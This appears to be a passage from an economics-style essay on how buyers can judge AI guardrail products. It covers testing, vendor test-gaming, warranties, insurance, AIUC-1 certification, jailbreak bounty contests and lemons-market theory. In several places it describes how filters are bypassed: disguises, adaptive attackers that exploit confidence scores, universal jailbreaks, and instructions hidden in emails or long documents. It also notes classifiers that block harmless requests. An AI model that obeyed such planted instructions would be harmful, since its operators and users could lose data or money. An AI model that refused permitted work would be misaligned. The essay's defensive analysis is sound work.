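NSS Labs weights evasion heavily in its network tests because one disguise can get a whole class of threats past a product. Guardrail tests would benefit from the same rule. In the study by Hackett and colleagues, one of the 12 disguises beat every detector. A product that failed only against that disguise would still average 92% across all 12, but an attacker who knew about it would always get through.

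### How vendors can game a test

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The test was easy to detect because it followed a fixed, published driving pattern. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference when they drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

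A guardrail vendor could cheat in this way more easily than a carmaker, because the product often runs on the vendor's own computers and the laboratory needs an account to use it. The vendor could set a stricter threshold for that account during the test. The laboratory can check for this by repeating some of the attacks from a second account, bought through an ordinary customer. A large difference between the two accounts' results would be evidence of cheating, as the road tests were.

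Most vendors can raise their scores without cheating by training on the kinds of attack described in a published test plan. Keeping the attacks secret makes this harder, but then outsiders can't check whether the attacks were sensible, and a vendor can't properly dispute a failure without seeing the prompt that caused it. The laboratory can address both objections by publishing the attacks after the test.

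Those attacks are then useless for the next round, so the laboratory has to replace them. This makes scores hard to compare over time, because a product that falls from 90% to 80% may have become worse or may have faced harder attacks. The laboratory could also test a detector that never changes, such as the discontinued LLM Guard. If its score also falls by ten points, the attacks have probably become harder.

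A fixed list of attacks doesn't adapt to the product being tested, even if the attacks are new. Human red teams and attacking programs do adapt, but people differ in skill. If one tester attacked product A and another attacked product B, the results might reflect differences between the testers more than between the products. Each tester should attack every product, and the order should vary between testers, because tricks learned on the first product help against the second.

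The laboratory also has to set limits on the attackers' hours, attempts and computing power in advance. Otherwise, it could make nearly any product look weak by persisting, or strong by stopping early. Attacks that adapt to each product will inevitably differ between products, and a vendor may object to this. But the laboratory can still test every product with the same attackers and the same resources, which is arguably the equal treatment that matters.

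### What a useful result would report

A single percentage doesn't show how hard the attackers had to work. A more useful report would state how many tries they needed for their first success. The table gives invented results for two products and for the same assistant without a guardrail. The attackers had 40 forbidden tasks and up to 1,000 tries at each.

| | No guardrail | Product A | Product B |
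|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks achieved within 10 tries | 30 | 22 | 6 |
| Tasks achieved within 100 tries | 38 | 30 | 14 |
| Tasks achieved within 1,000 tries | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Median tries to first success | 5 | 8 | 240 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Attackers typically needed 30 times as many tries to beat B as to beat A, although the attack success rates after 1,000 tries were similar, at 85% for A and 78% for B. B is much better protection against someone who plants an instruction on a web page and never learns what happened, because that person may get only a few tries. Neither product is much use against a patient attacker who can practise on a copy of it.

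A laboratory can convert the number of attempts an attack takes into the attacker's cost. If each attempt costs two cents in computing, the median cost of a first success is 16 cents against product A (8 attempts) and $4.80 against product B (240 attempts). Either cost would deter a casual attacker more than a thief who expects to steal thousands of dollars. For human attackers, the laboratory could report hours of work instead.

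The median is more useful than the average because nobody knows how many tries the unfinished tasks would have taken. The column without a guardrail shows that the attackers were competent and separates the product's contribution from the model's own resistance. Readers would also need to know the product's version and settings, the test date, and whether the attackers saw only the verdict or also a confidence score. The report should give the best tester's results alongside the typical ones, because a company has to worry about the best attacker it is likely to meet.

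### How people use a quality label

Even a good test helps only if buyers act on the result. Erlei and colleagues measured how much a partly reliable label improved participants' choices between deciding for themselves and delegating to one of ten AI systems. The decisions covered ten skin images that might show cancer, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews, and each right answer earned 30 coins. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

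Three groups of 50 people each saw no information about quality, and had three, six or nine lemons among the ten systems. Another three groups of 50 had the same numbers of lemons but saw an accuracy label, which was "high" for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A seventh group, of 30 people, had nine lemons and saw enough information to identify the one good system.

The first two columns of figures in the table follow from the design, in which good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The last column is the measured gain from the label over ten decisions.

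| Lemons among ten systems | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a system labelled "high" | Extra coins with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% | 36.4 |
| Six | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| Nine | 23% | 34% | 8.0 |

With six lemons, delegating was a worse choice than deciding alone, but the label made it a better one. Participants with the label did nearly as well with six lemons as with three. The label led people to choose better systems but not to delegate more often. With nine lemons, the gain from the label was too small to distinguish from chance. Even a system labelled "high" was wrong about two-thirds of the time, so people would have done best to ignore the AI systems. Participants in the two groups with nine lemons and incomplete information still delegated about a third of their decisions.

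The group with full information earned 91.4 coins more per ten decisions than the group that had nine lemons and no label. Participants with full information could always find the good system, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. On average they earned 147 coins less than the 810 they could have expected from delegating every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as possible reasons, but they didn't test them.

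The finding about partial labels probably applies to companies better than the finding about underuse. Participants who decided for themselves could do the task, even if less well. A company can't have its staff read every message in place of a guardrail, so without one it has to limit what the assistant can do or go without protection. A company might still ignore a good test result for other reasons, such as an existing contract with another vendor.

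In some ways, the participants had an easier task than corporate buyers. They learned after every decision whether the answer was right, whereas a company seldom finds out that its guardrail missed an attack. They also knew how often the label was wrong, and no seller could influence the label. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is harder to communicate than accuracy, and that people might underestimate risks even with full disclosure. However, a company can employ specialists and spend weeks on one purchase, while the participants were members of the public making 30 quick choices for small sums.

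The label helped buyers least where lemons were most common, and the results against adaptive attackers suggest that guardrail buyers may face such a market. If nine of ten products are lemons, and three of the lemons earn the label along with the good product, a labelled product has only a 25% chance of being good. If the laboratory used stronger attacks, so that only one lemon earned the label, the chance would rise to 50%.

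## Warranties, insurance and bounties as evidence of quality

Buyers can learn something about a product from whether its vendor is willing to promise compensation for failures, because a vendor with a weaker product should expect to pay out more. A laboratory report describes how the product performed on the day of the test, but nobody has to pay if the product fails a month later.

### What a promise to pay costs a weak vendor

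Two vendors sell guardrail products that look the same to buyers. The robust product has a 2% chance of failing a customer in a given year, and the weak one has a 40% chance. If each vendor offered a warranty that pays the customer 1,000 after a failure, the robust vendor would expect to pay out 20 per customer a year, and the weak vendor 400.

A warranty might cost a robust vendor 20 per customer in expected payouts and a weak vendor 400. If buyers will pay 100 more for a product with the warranty, the robust vendor gains 80 per customer by offering it and the weak vendor loses 300. Only the robust vendor offers it, so buyers can tell the two apart without testing either product. Any premium between 20 and 400 works too, which meets Spence's condition for an informative signal. Vendors also can't prepare for a warranty as they can for a benchmark, because the attackers who trigger the payouts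 choose their own methods.

The payment has to be larger if failures are rare. In the earlier example of a company that seldom meets a determined attacker, the yearly chance of a known breach was 0.25% with a robust product and 2% with a weak one. A warranty that pays 1,000 would then cost the robust vendor 2.50 on average and the weak vendor 20, so both would profit by offering it for 100. For the weak vendor to lose money at that price, the warranty would have to pay more than 5,000 (100/0.02). It would also have to pay less than 40,000 (100/0.0025), because above that the robust vendor would lose money too.

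### Disputed claims, careless customers and shared attacks

A vendor with a weak guardrail can afford to offer a warranty if it seldom has to pay. Customers miss many successful attacks, and the vendor can dispute the ones they notice. If an assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an email and sends out private files, the guardrail vendor can say that the model should have refused, or that the customer gave the assistant too much access. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that without proper technical logs it is often impossible to tell a model error from a configuration mistake.

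A warranty may also make customers careless. A company that expects compensation might let its assistant send email without approval, which gives attackers more opportunities. The table shows what each vendor gains or loses per customer by offering the warranty for 100, assuming carelessness raises the failure rates to 15% and 50%.

| | Robust vendor | Weak vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for every failure | +80 | −300 |
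| Vendor pays for one failure in five | +96 | +20 |
| Vendor pays for every failure, but customers are careless | −50 | −400 |

Both vendors offer the warranty in the second case and neither does in the third, so buyers learn nothing about quality from it. A vendor can discourage customers from being careless by requiring precautions, but each requirement gives the vendor another reason to refuse a claim.

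Customers may also all have failures at once, because they run the same classifier. With 100 customers, the robust vendor collects 10,000 a year for the warranty. If failures are independent, it can expect about two claims a year, costing 2,000 in total. If instead a single new attack defeats the classifier for every customer at once, the vendor has no claims in most years but 100 claims in one year out of 50. The average cost is the same, but the vendor needs 100,000 to pay the claims in the bad year.

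Trout and colleagues list universal jailbreaks and prompt injections that spread from agent to agent among the possible causes of such losses. So far, researchers have only demonstrated these attacks, and none has caused a major loss. The report attributes this partly to fast patching.

A weak start-up may offer a warranty precisely because it couldn't pay if all its customers claimed at once. Suppose it has 5,000 in the bank and charges its 100 customers a total of 10,000 for the warranty, and there is a 40% chance that one attack will hit them all. If the attack doesn't happen, the start-up keeps the 10,000. If it does, the start-up pays out all 15,000 and closes, leaving 85,000 of claims unpaid. On average it gains 0.6 × 10,000 − 0.4 × 5,000, or 4,000. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), which studies liability pledges by professional firms, states, "A promise larger than what can be collected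 is not a promise". A buyer should therefore find out who would pay the claims and whether they have the money.

Finally, the vendor may not know its own failure rate. A vendor that thinks 2% and 40% are equally likely expects to pay out 210 per customer, so it won't offer the warranty for 100 even if its product is robust. A weak vendor that wrongly believes its rate is 2% will offer it, so the warranty shows only that the vendor is confident. But if the overconfident vendor has 100 customers, it will face about 40 claims in the first year and will probably withdraw the offer. A warranty that a vendor has kept up for several years, with a record of paid claims, is therefore much better evidence than a new one.

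### What vendors' contracts promise

Guardrail contracts tend to protect the vendor. SafePrompt sells a prompt-injection filter "as is", and its *Terms of Service* limit its liability to the past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, including when an injection gets through. A customer paying $50 a month could recover at most $600, and would first have to show that SafePrompt was liable. Amazon's standard customer agreement also bases its liability limit on the previous 12 months' fees. LLM Guard is released under the open-source MIT licence, which disclaims all warranties and liability.

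Such clauses are normal for software, and vendors of good and bad products alike use them, so a buyer can't conclude from them that SafePrompt's filter is worse than others. Its terms are at least unusually clear about missed injections.

Some vendors of other security products have promised more. Cymmetria sold software that led intruders to decoys. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cymmetria Offers $1M Warranty To Make Cybersecurity More Accountable*, the company offered a $1 million warranty to enterprise customers harmed by attacks the software missed. A guardrail buyer would want a similar promise.

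Root Evidence, which helps companies estimate the cost of unfixed security flaws, sells a warranty with its platform. The maximum payment is $1 million for companies with revenue of up to $10 million and $5 million for those with $500 million or more. The warranty covers the direct costs of a "qualifying breach", such as a ransom payment, if the loss exceeds $5,000. Customers can use it once in 12 months. The minimum loss and the limit of one claim leave customers some reason to be careful, but the warranty's value as evidence of the product's quality depends on which breaches qualify.

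Armilla offers something closer to a guardrail warranty. Its *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes a warranty that AI vendors can give their customers. The insurer Chaucer and the reinsurer Greenlight Re back the warranty, so the customer doesn't have to rely on a start-up's ability to pay. GARP, an association of risk professionals, reports that Lloyd's of London partnered with Armilla on a warranty for AI that underperforms.

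The value of a performance warranty depends on how the contract measures performance. A vendor could guarantee that its guardrail would catch 97% of a fixed list of attacks, and meet that guarantee even if adaptive attackers regularly bypassed the product. To cover robustness, the contract would have to name a tester and a number of tries, say 200, and require the vendor to pay if the tester succeeded in fewer.

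### Insurance for AI agents

A company can also insure itself against losses caused by its AI agent. Most such cover is accidental, because it comes from older policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that these policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers haven't priced the risk separately, so a company's premium isn't evidence of its guardrail's quality.

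Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* notes that several insurers have no current plans to use the exclusions they have filed, but could apply them at renewal. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers were excluding AI faster than they were adding cover for it. Kenneally's company plans to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risks, so it would benefit if insurers covered more of them.

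Even without an exclusion, it may be unclear which policy applies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report co-published by the insurer AXA XL that gives four examples: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. Each involves different policies, but AXA XL doesn't specify which. A prompt injection could cause at least two of these losses, depending on what the assistant did. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) raises the question of whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under a traditional policy. An insurer might ask this after a prompt injection, because the agent that did the damage belonged to the policyholder.

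Dedicated AI policies are more explicit. According to Trout and colleagues, they cover risks such as invented answers, data leaks, copyright infringement and damage to a company's reputation, with limits of up to $50 million. S&P Global describes a product from the start-up Testudo for companies whose generative AI "causes harm". Insurers exclude events such as large outages at the developer of the underlying model, to avoid paying many claims for one failure. Trout and colleagues recommend also excluding losses from defects in that model. This would be a problem for guardrail customers, because if a guardrail misses an injection and the model obeys it, the insurer could blame the model and refuse to pay.

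Insurers also face a lemons problem. If half of the vendors in the earlier example were robust and an insurer charged every vendor the average expected payout of 210, the robust vendors would pay more than ten times their expected losses and would stop buying insurance.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI systems by attacking them and to set premiums based on the results. They argue that CaMeL, which builds protection into an agent's design, should earn a lower premium than a detector that a creative attacker can get past. Insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good computer security, and safety-based price differences between nuclear plants reach about 40%. If AI insurers did the same, a company could ask for quotes with two different guardrail products. The difference between the quotes would be an estimate of the products' relative robustness, made by an insurer that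 loses money if it is wrong. But Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, which is much of what a guardrail is supposed to stop.

### AIUC-1 and the first certified policy

That report's lead author and two others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines testing with insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC launched with a standard called AIUC-1, audits against it, and liability cover for AI vendors and their customers. The standard has more than 50 requirements and applies to AI agents, not to guardrail products by themselves. But AIUC-1's *Security* lists real-time input filtering among the requirements, so a developer may buy a guardrail product to help an agent pass the audit.

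The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that AIUC first helps the applicant fix any gaps, then tests the agent for problems including prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. An audit of the evidence follows. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the agent undergoes new technical tests at least every three months. This makes it harder for a vendor to pass once and then cut its research.

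Trout and colleagues compared AIUC-1 with three other frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, and found that only AIUC-1 required set scores in performance tests. They disclosed their connection with AIUC and listed the standard's drawbacks, such as its heavier burden on companies. Required scores improve on documents alone, but how much they show about robustness depends on how hard the testers try.

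On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice agents, announced the first insurance policy based on the certificate. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks, unauthorised advice and invented answers that cause financial loss. The agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which ElevenLabs presents as confirmation of their robustness. Its announcement doesn't give the number of failed tests or the effort behind each attack. It also omits the policy's limits and exclusions, so readers can't tell how much money the insurers have staked on the result, which is what would make the policy informative.

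Zeltser objects in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders answer that claims on certified agents would cost AIUC money, so it has a reason to be strict.

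That answer depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose it earns 10,000 by certifying a weak agent whose insured losses will average 40,000. If AIUC pays all the claims, it loses 30,000 and should refuse the certificate. If it pays a tenth of them, it gains 6,000 by certifying the agent. AIUC's head, Rune Kvist, says in the ElevenLabs announcement that "leading insurers" are offering the cover, which suggests that they bear at least part of the risk. That gives them a reason to check AIUC's tests, but a buyer should still ask how the losses are divided.

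### Bounties and the cost of a break

A vendor that offers a bounty pays outsiders who find and report ways to break its product. Nobody has to suffer a loss or prove who was at fault before the vendor pays. Bounties also cost more for vendors with weaker products. At 5,000 for each new break, a vendor pays 10,000 a year if outsiders report two breaks and 200,000 if they report 40.

An unclaimed bounty can indicate that a break costs more than the reward. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a program's security by the market price of a new way to break it. A guardrail vendor could offer a reward of 1,000 and double it every month. If nobody claimed 8,000 but somebody claimed 16,000, the cost of a break would probably lie between the two. Someone who found a break early could wait for a larger reward, but another tester might claim the reward first.

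An unclaimed bounty is evidence that a product is hard to break only if testers expect the reward to cover their effort. Say a skilled tester needs 200 hours to break a product and values an hour at 100, so a break costs 20,000. A reward of 25,000 exceeds that cost, but if the tester sees a 50% chance that somebody else will get there first and a 10% chance that the vendor will refuse to pay, the expected reward is only 25,000 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 11,250. If every tester reasons this way, the reward goes unclaimed even though a break costs less than 25,000.

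An unclaimed reward is weak evidence of a product's quality unless enough skilled people know about the reward and have the access a real attacker would have. The vendor also needs clear rules and a reputation for paying promptly. If criminals would pay more for the same break, the finder may sell it to them instead. Contracts can also deter testers. SovereignShield's *Terms of Service* (2026), for an AI firewall, restrict reverse-engineering the filter's logic, which is close to what an adaptive tester does.

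Anthropic has run two contests on classifiers that protect its Claude models against requests for help with dangerous weapons. In the first, in 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. Those hours are better evidence of the classifiers' quality than the size of the reward. At $100 an hour, the group's work would have cost about $300,000, but the average participant stopped after about 16 hours, or $1,600 worth of work. The classifiers succeeded partly by refusing many requests that were harmless, which hurt ordinary users, so contest rules should limit false alarms.

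Anthropic then reduced the false alarms and opened a new version to the public in February 2025. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That is about $15 per hour worked, much less than professional testers charge. Many participants probably took part for fun or reputation, so a company that had to hire people for the same work would pay more.

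Another contest suggests that breaking an AI agent can be very cheap. In spring 2025, the security start-up Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on agents built on 22 models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The prize money comes to less than $3 per success, although many successes were probably variations on the same trick.

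OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent. It accepted only vetted applicants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. These restrictions are sensible when the answers could help someone make a weapon, but they mean outsiders may never learn whether anyone claimed the reward. A guardrail vendor could keep the winning attacks secret until it had blocked them and still publish the reward, the number of testers, the hours they spent and whether anyone succeeded.

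## Whether the market rewards robustness or certifiable features

A guardrail vendor can assign its engineers to features that buyers can check, such as logs and certificates, or to making the product harder for attackers to bypass. If buyers pay only for what they can check, the vendor has a reason to neglect robustness. Economists have a standard model of this problem, and vendors' price lists and release notes from 2025 and 2026 provide a partial test of whether vendors behave as the model predicts.

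### A vendor with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone who has several tasks when only some of them are easy to measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics fear will lead teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

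The same reasoning may explain why homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and such a clause would be easy to write. A builder in a hurry takes less care over details, and a homeowner can't easily specify that care in a contract. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus. Their proof assumes that the builder will willingly do some work without a bonus.

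Now suppose a guardrail vendor puts f units of effort into certifiable features and r units into robustness. Buyers pay p for each unit of f and nothing for r, which they can't see. The vendor still values each unit of r at 6, out of professional pride. The total cost of the effort is f²/2 + r²/2 + fr/2, where the last term makes the two kinds of work compete for the same engineers. The vendor adds effort of each kind until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

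p = f + r/2

6 = r + f/2

If p is 6, the vendor puts 4 units of work into features and 4 into robustness. If p rises to 9, it puts 8 into features and 2 into robustness. At 12, it stops working on robustness.

The result changes if the two kinds of work don't affect each other's cost, or if each makes the other cheaper. The table shows the vendor's robustness effort when the last term of the cost formula is +fr/2, zero and −fr/2.

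| Buyers' payment per unit of features | Robustness effort if the tasks compete | If they are independent | If they help each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 16 |

When the two kinds of work compete, each extra unit of feature work displaces half a unit of robustness work. If buyers value a unit of either at 12, an extra unit of features gains them only 12 − 12/2, or 6, so the best price for it is 6. At that price, buyers and sellers together gain 96 after the cost of the work. At a price of 12 they gain 72, less than the 90 they would gain if buyers paid nothing for features.

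A single buyer can't apply this advice, because a vendor won't change its plans for one customer. Auditors and large purchasers can influence how much vendors across the market earn from each feature. They could also follow another recommendation from the model, which is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For example, a company might buy logging from one supplier and attack detection from another, so that the second has no certification work to distract it from detection.

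Vendors' release notes contain examples of work on certifiable features and work on robustness both competing and helping each other. Lakera added a detailed response that gives customers each detector's confidence score. Customers can use the scores to tune the product, but an attacker with an account could use them too, because the search program that Nasr and colleagues used against filters relied on confidence scores. Another part of the same product already provided the scores, so the change may have done little harm.

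Lakera's log page lets customers report misclassified messages in bulk, and the company has used customer feedback to update its prompt injection models. An auditor can confirm that the logs exist, and they also supply training data. This feedback may be skewed, because customers notice wrongly blocked messages far more often than missed attacks, so their reports will mostly train the detector to block less.

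### No premium for a more robust tier

In a lemons market, buyers pay no premium for robustness. Amazon's guardrail offers an unusually clean comparison because one vendor sells two versions. In June 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier that handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* calls it "more robust" against prompt attacks than the older Classic tier. Yet both tiers cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units (blocks of up to 1,000 characters), according to AWS's price page, *Amazon Bedrock*.

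The equal price fits the lemons theory, since customers can't confirm that the newer tier is more robust. But they can easily confirm that it supports more languages, and Amazon doesn't charge extra for those either. Amazon may want customers to move to the new version. The simplest version of the theory also predicts that a vendor won't build a better filter if it can't charge more for it, but Amazon says it built one.

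Prices for individual checks are a little more informative. Through a newer interface, Amazon charges $0.08 per 1,000 text units for detecting prompt attacks and $0.10 for finding sensitive information. The second check is closer to what compliance staff ask for, but it may also cost more to run.

List prices differ widely between the large cloud companies. The table converts them to a common unit at four characters per token, the ratio Google uses to state its own limits. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes.

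| Product | List price | Approximate price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Model Armor, above the free allowance | $0.10 per million tokens | $0.10 |
| Amazon, prompt attack check alone | $0.08 per 1,000 text units | $0.32 |
| Amazon, full content filters | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | $0.60 |
| Microsoft, text features including Prompt Shields | $0.38 per 1,000 text records | $1.52 |

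The Microsoft figure comes from Turbo360, which sells software for managing cloud costs. Turbo360 notes that Microsoft doesn't price its text features individually. Amazon and Microsoft bill a short message as a full unit, so their real prices are higher for a typical chatbot.

Microsoft's rate is about 15 times Google's. If the market paid for robustness, the more expensive product should be much harder to bypass, but no public adaptive test covers all three products on equal terms. The closest evidence is Unit 42's study, which used a static test and withheld the platforms' names. A buyer therefore can't tell whether the higher price reflects robustness, and a vendor has no easy way to prove that it does.

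Prices have also fallen, but this looks more like the result of falling computing costs or competition for cloud customers than of a lemons market. In a lemons market, prices fall because buyers expect worse products and better vendors leave. AWS cut the price of its content filters by 80%, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, from 1 December 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). It later added a better version at no extra charge, and the price was still the same in August 2026.

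### What vendors change in their products

Release notes give a rough idea of where a vendor's effort goes. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* has 51 dated entries from February 2025 to October 2026. Nine report better detection of prompt injections and jailbreaks, all without figures. Another nine cover only the regions where the product runs or customers' data stays. Others announce integrations with Google's own services, or compliance with FedRAMP High, an American government security standard for cloud services.

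The number of entries is a poor measure of effort, because retraining a detector may take months while launching in a new region may take days. Three of the nine detection entries also cover the same filter version becoming available in different regions. Even so, Google is clearly still working on detection, which a vendor that cared only about certificates would have abandoned.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* suggests that customers ask for fewer false positives. Four of its five entries mention reducing them, and the latest, from September 2026, describes minor changes to "address reported false positives". Customers notice false positives, so they can reward a vendor that reduces them. A low false positive rate isn't a certifiable feature in the usual sense, but it competes with robustness in the same way. A vendor that achieves it by making its filter more lenient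 will satisfy customers but let more attacks through.

Check Point's product has a similar record. Lakera's *Container version* (2026) reports a prompt injection model retrained to cover new attack variants. Alongside this, Lakera lists charts of response times, risk ratings that match agents to the OWASP and MITRE ATLAS lists of threats, and a simulator that shows how often past traffic would have triggered each sensitivity setting. A customer can use the simulator to see how many more messages a stricter setting would have flagged, but not how many attacks both settings missed.

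The token limit in Google's product is certifiable, and raising it improves robustness. A low limit may let an attacker hide an instruction deep in a long document. In May 2025 the product's filters could handle up to 2,000 tokens. The limit for injection detection rose to 10,000 in July 2025 and to 65,536 in August 2026. Anyone can read the limit in the documentation, so a buyer can reward Google for raising it.

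Vendors also publish research on robustness. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks guardrails against a range of jailbreaks. Everyone who wrote it works at IBM, which makes Granite Guardian. Such work takes skilled people's time, so it is some evidence that vendors do not entirely neglect robustness. But a vendor can use a paper as advertising, and can publish a comparison without improving its own product.

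### New money and open distrust

If hidden quality were driving out good vendors, more of them should be leaving. The only product that has clearly ended is LLM Guard, after Palo Alto Networks bought its maker, and its test results don't suggest it was especially good. Meanwhile, according to Arcjet's *AI agent security platforms*, Noma Security announced $100 million in funding in July 2025, and Onyx Security launched in March 2026 with $40 million. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* lists 238 commercial products and 40 open-source ones, though these cover all of AI security, including testing tools.

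The theory predicts that good vendors leave, which a count of all vendors can't test. Someone would have to rank products in an adaptive test and check a few years later whether the best ones had survived. Venture capital also delays any departures, because it lets start-ups sell below cost for years. Both companies also sell much more than filters. Besides protecting a customer's AI agents in use, Noma's platform finds them, checks how they are set up and attacks them in tests. Investors may be betting on these additional features, which a customer can see working.

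Distrust of guardrails is easy to find among people who sell alternatives. In *AI Guardrails Are Useless*, Pelaseyed (2026), who co-founded the AI security company Superagent and argues for guardrails built around each customer's own agent, calls most products "security theater" that ticks boxes. Buyers refusing to pay or cancelling projects because of distrust would be stronger evidence. Red Hat reports something like this, naming lack of confidence in security as a primary reason many AI pilots never reach production. Akerlof would have counted those abandoned projects as part of the cost of hidden quality. However, Red Hat gives no figures, and a company that doubts every guardrail may just be well informed about what filters can do.

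### Filters that come with something else

Many buyers get a filter with another product and never choose one themselves. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* comes with a subscription to Gemini Enterprise, and paid subscriptions to Google's Security Command Center include three billion tokens a month, worth only $300 at the list price. InfoQ (2025) reported that Model Armor was also available in every tier of Apigee, Google's service for managing connections between programs.

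Acquisitions extend the practice. Check Point now sells Lakera's products under its own names, and ChannelE2E, a trade publication, reports that companies that manage security for others can offer these products through the same Check Point portal they already use for networks and email. Offering a rival filter would mean a new contract, new training and another bill, so these companies would consider one only if it were noticeably better.

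Bundling can make a robust product unprofitable even when buyers see quality perfectly. In the earlier example, a robust product was worth 400 to a customer and cost 300 to supply, while a weak one was worth 100. A customer who already gets the weak product free in a bundle gains only 300 by switching to the robust one, so its vendor can't charge more than it costs to supply. If customers can't see quality and think that half of the stand-alone products are robust, they expect an average value of 250 and will pay at most 150 to switch.

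Selling a filter as part of a bundle can also favor robustness. A large vendor can spread the cost of its research over many more customers, and a public failure of its filter could hurt sales of its other products under the same name. But the vendor earns almost nothing from better attack detection if the filter doesn't affect sales, for example because customers choose the suite for its firewall and price.

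### Other explanations for weak filters

Filters may be weak for reasons other than hidden quality. Researchers could check whether hidden quality is the cause by giving half of a group of buyers the results of a trustworthy adaptive test just before they choose a product, and giving the other half nothing. If hidden quality is the problem, the informed buyers will pay more than the others for the products that did best. If both groups choose the same products at the same prices, something else is keeping the filters weak.

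The test might also show no difference between products, because nobody can yet build a robust filter at any price. Van hamme's *Lessons from the Blue41 x OWASP workshop on breaking AI guardrails* describes a session in which security professionals built guardrails to protect secrets, then attacked one another's and broke all of them within 40 minutes. Blue41 is a start-up that sells a different kind of protection, and filters built in a workshop are surely weaker than commercial ones. But the experiments by Nasr and colleagues against established filters support the same conclusion.

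Filters that companies build for themselves can help separate this explanation from the lemons account. Such a company knows how much work went into its filter and can test it without limit. If these filters are no harder to break than those on sale, the obstacle is technical. Anthropic's classifiers against dangerous-weapons requests held up far better in the company's 2025 public contest than any filter did in the study of 12 defences, which suggests that money and motivation can produce some robustness. However, the classifiers covered a narrow subject, whereas a guardrail against prompt injection has to protect against any instruction that an outsider might plant.

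Buyers may also want protection only from common attacks. A shop that expects amateur attackers has little reason to pay for resistance to professional criminals, and most companies have yet to suffer a serious prompt injection. If this explains the market, a bank that faces more capable attackers would pay extra for a tougher product, and vendors would offer one. If quality is hidden, the bank can't identify the tougher product and ends up with the same filter as the shop. A credible high-security version sold at a higher price would therefore count against the lemons account. Amazon's Standard tier comes close, but Amazon recommends it to customers who work in several languages as well as to those who need higher accuracy, and charges the same for it as for the weaker tier.

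Companies may also spend too little on protection because much of the loss falls on their customers, as with the travel company that chose the weaker, certified product. Comparing purchases within one company can detect this. A company that cares mainly about its own losses will buy more protection for an agent that can pay its invoices than for one that reads customers' messages. If the problem were hidden quality, good protection would be equally hard to buy for both. A new law that made companies pay for leaks of customers' messages would be another test, since it would raise demand for robustness without giving buyers any new information.

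Finally, buyers may be paying for compliance and getting it. Red Hat's *Secure Model Inference with F5 AI Guardrails* presents F5's product as the way to get a chatbot through the security review it must pass before launch. The developers need the reviewer's approval, and a documented filter may get it even if the filter is easy to beat. If this motive dominates, companies will drop their guardrails when auditors stop asking for them, and companies that face no audits will seldom buy them.

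Compliance can still involve real protection. Pelaseyed compares an insurance company's AI agent revealing its hidden instructions with the same agent giving insurance advice that only a licensed person may give. The first failure is on OWASP's list, but the second could bring lawsuits and fines. A filter that reliably prevents such advice is valuable even if it does little against a clever attacker. Regulators can see this failure in the conversation log, so a vendor that prevents it has a good chance of getting paid for its work.

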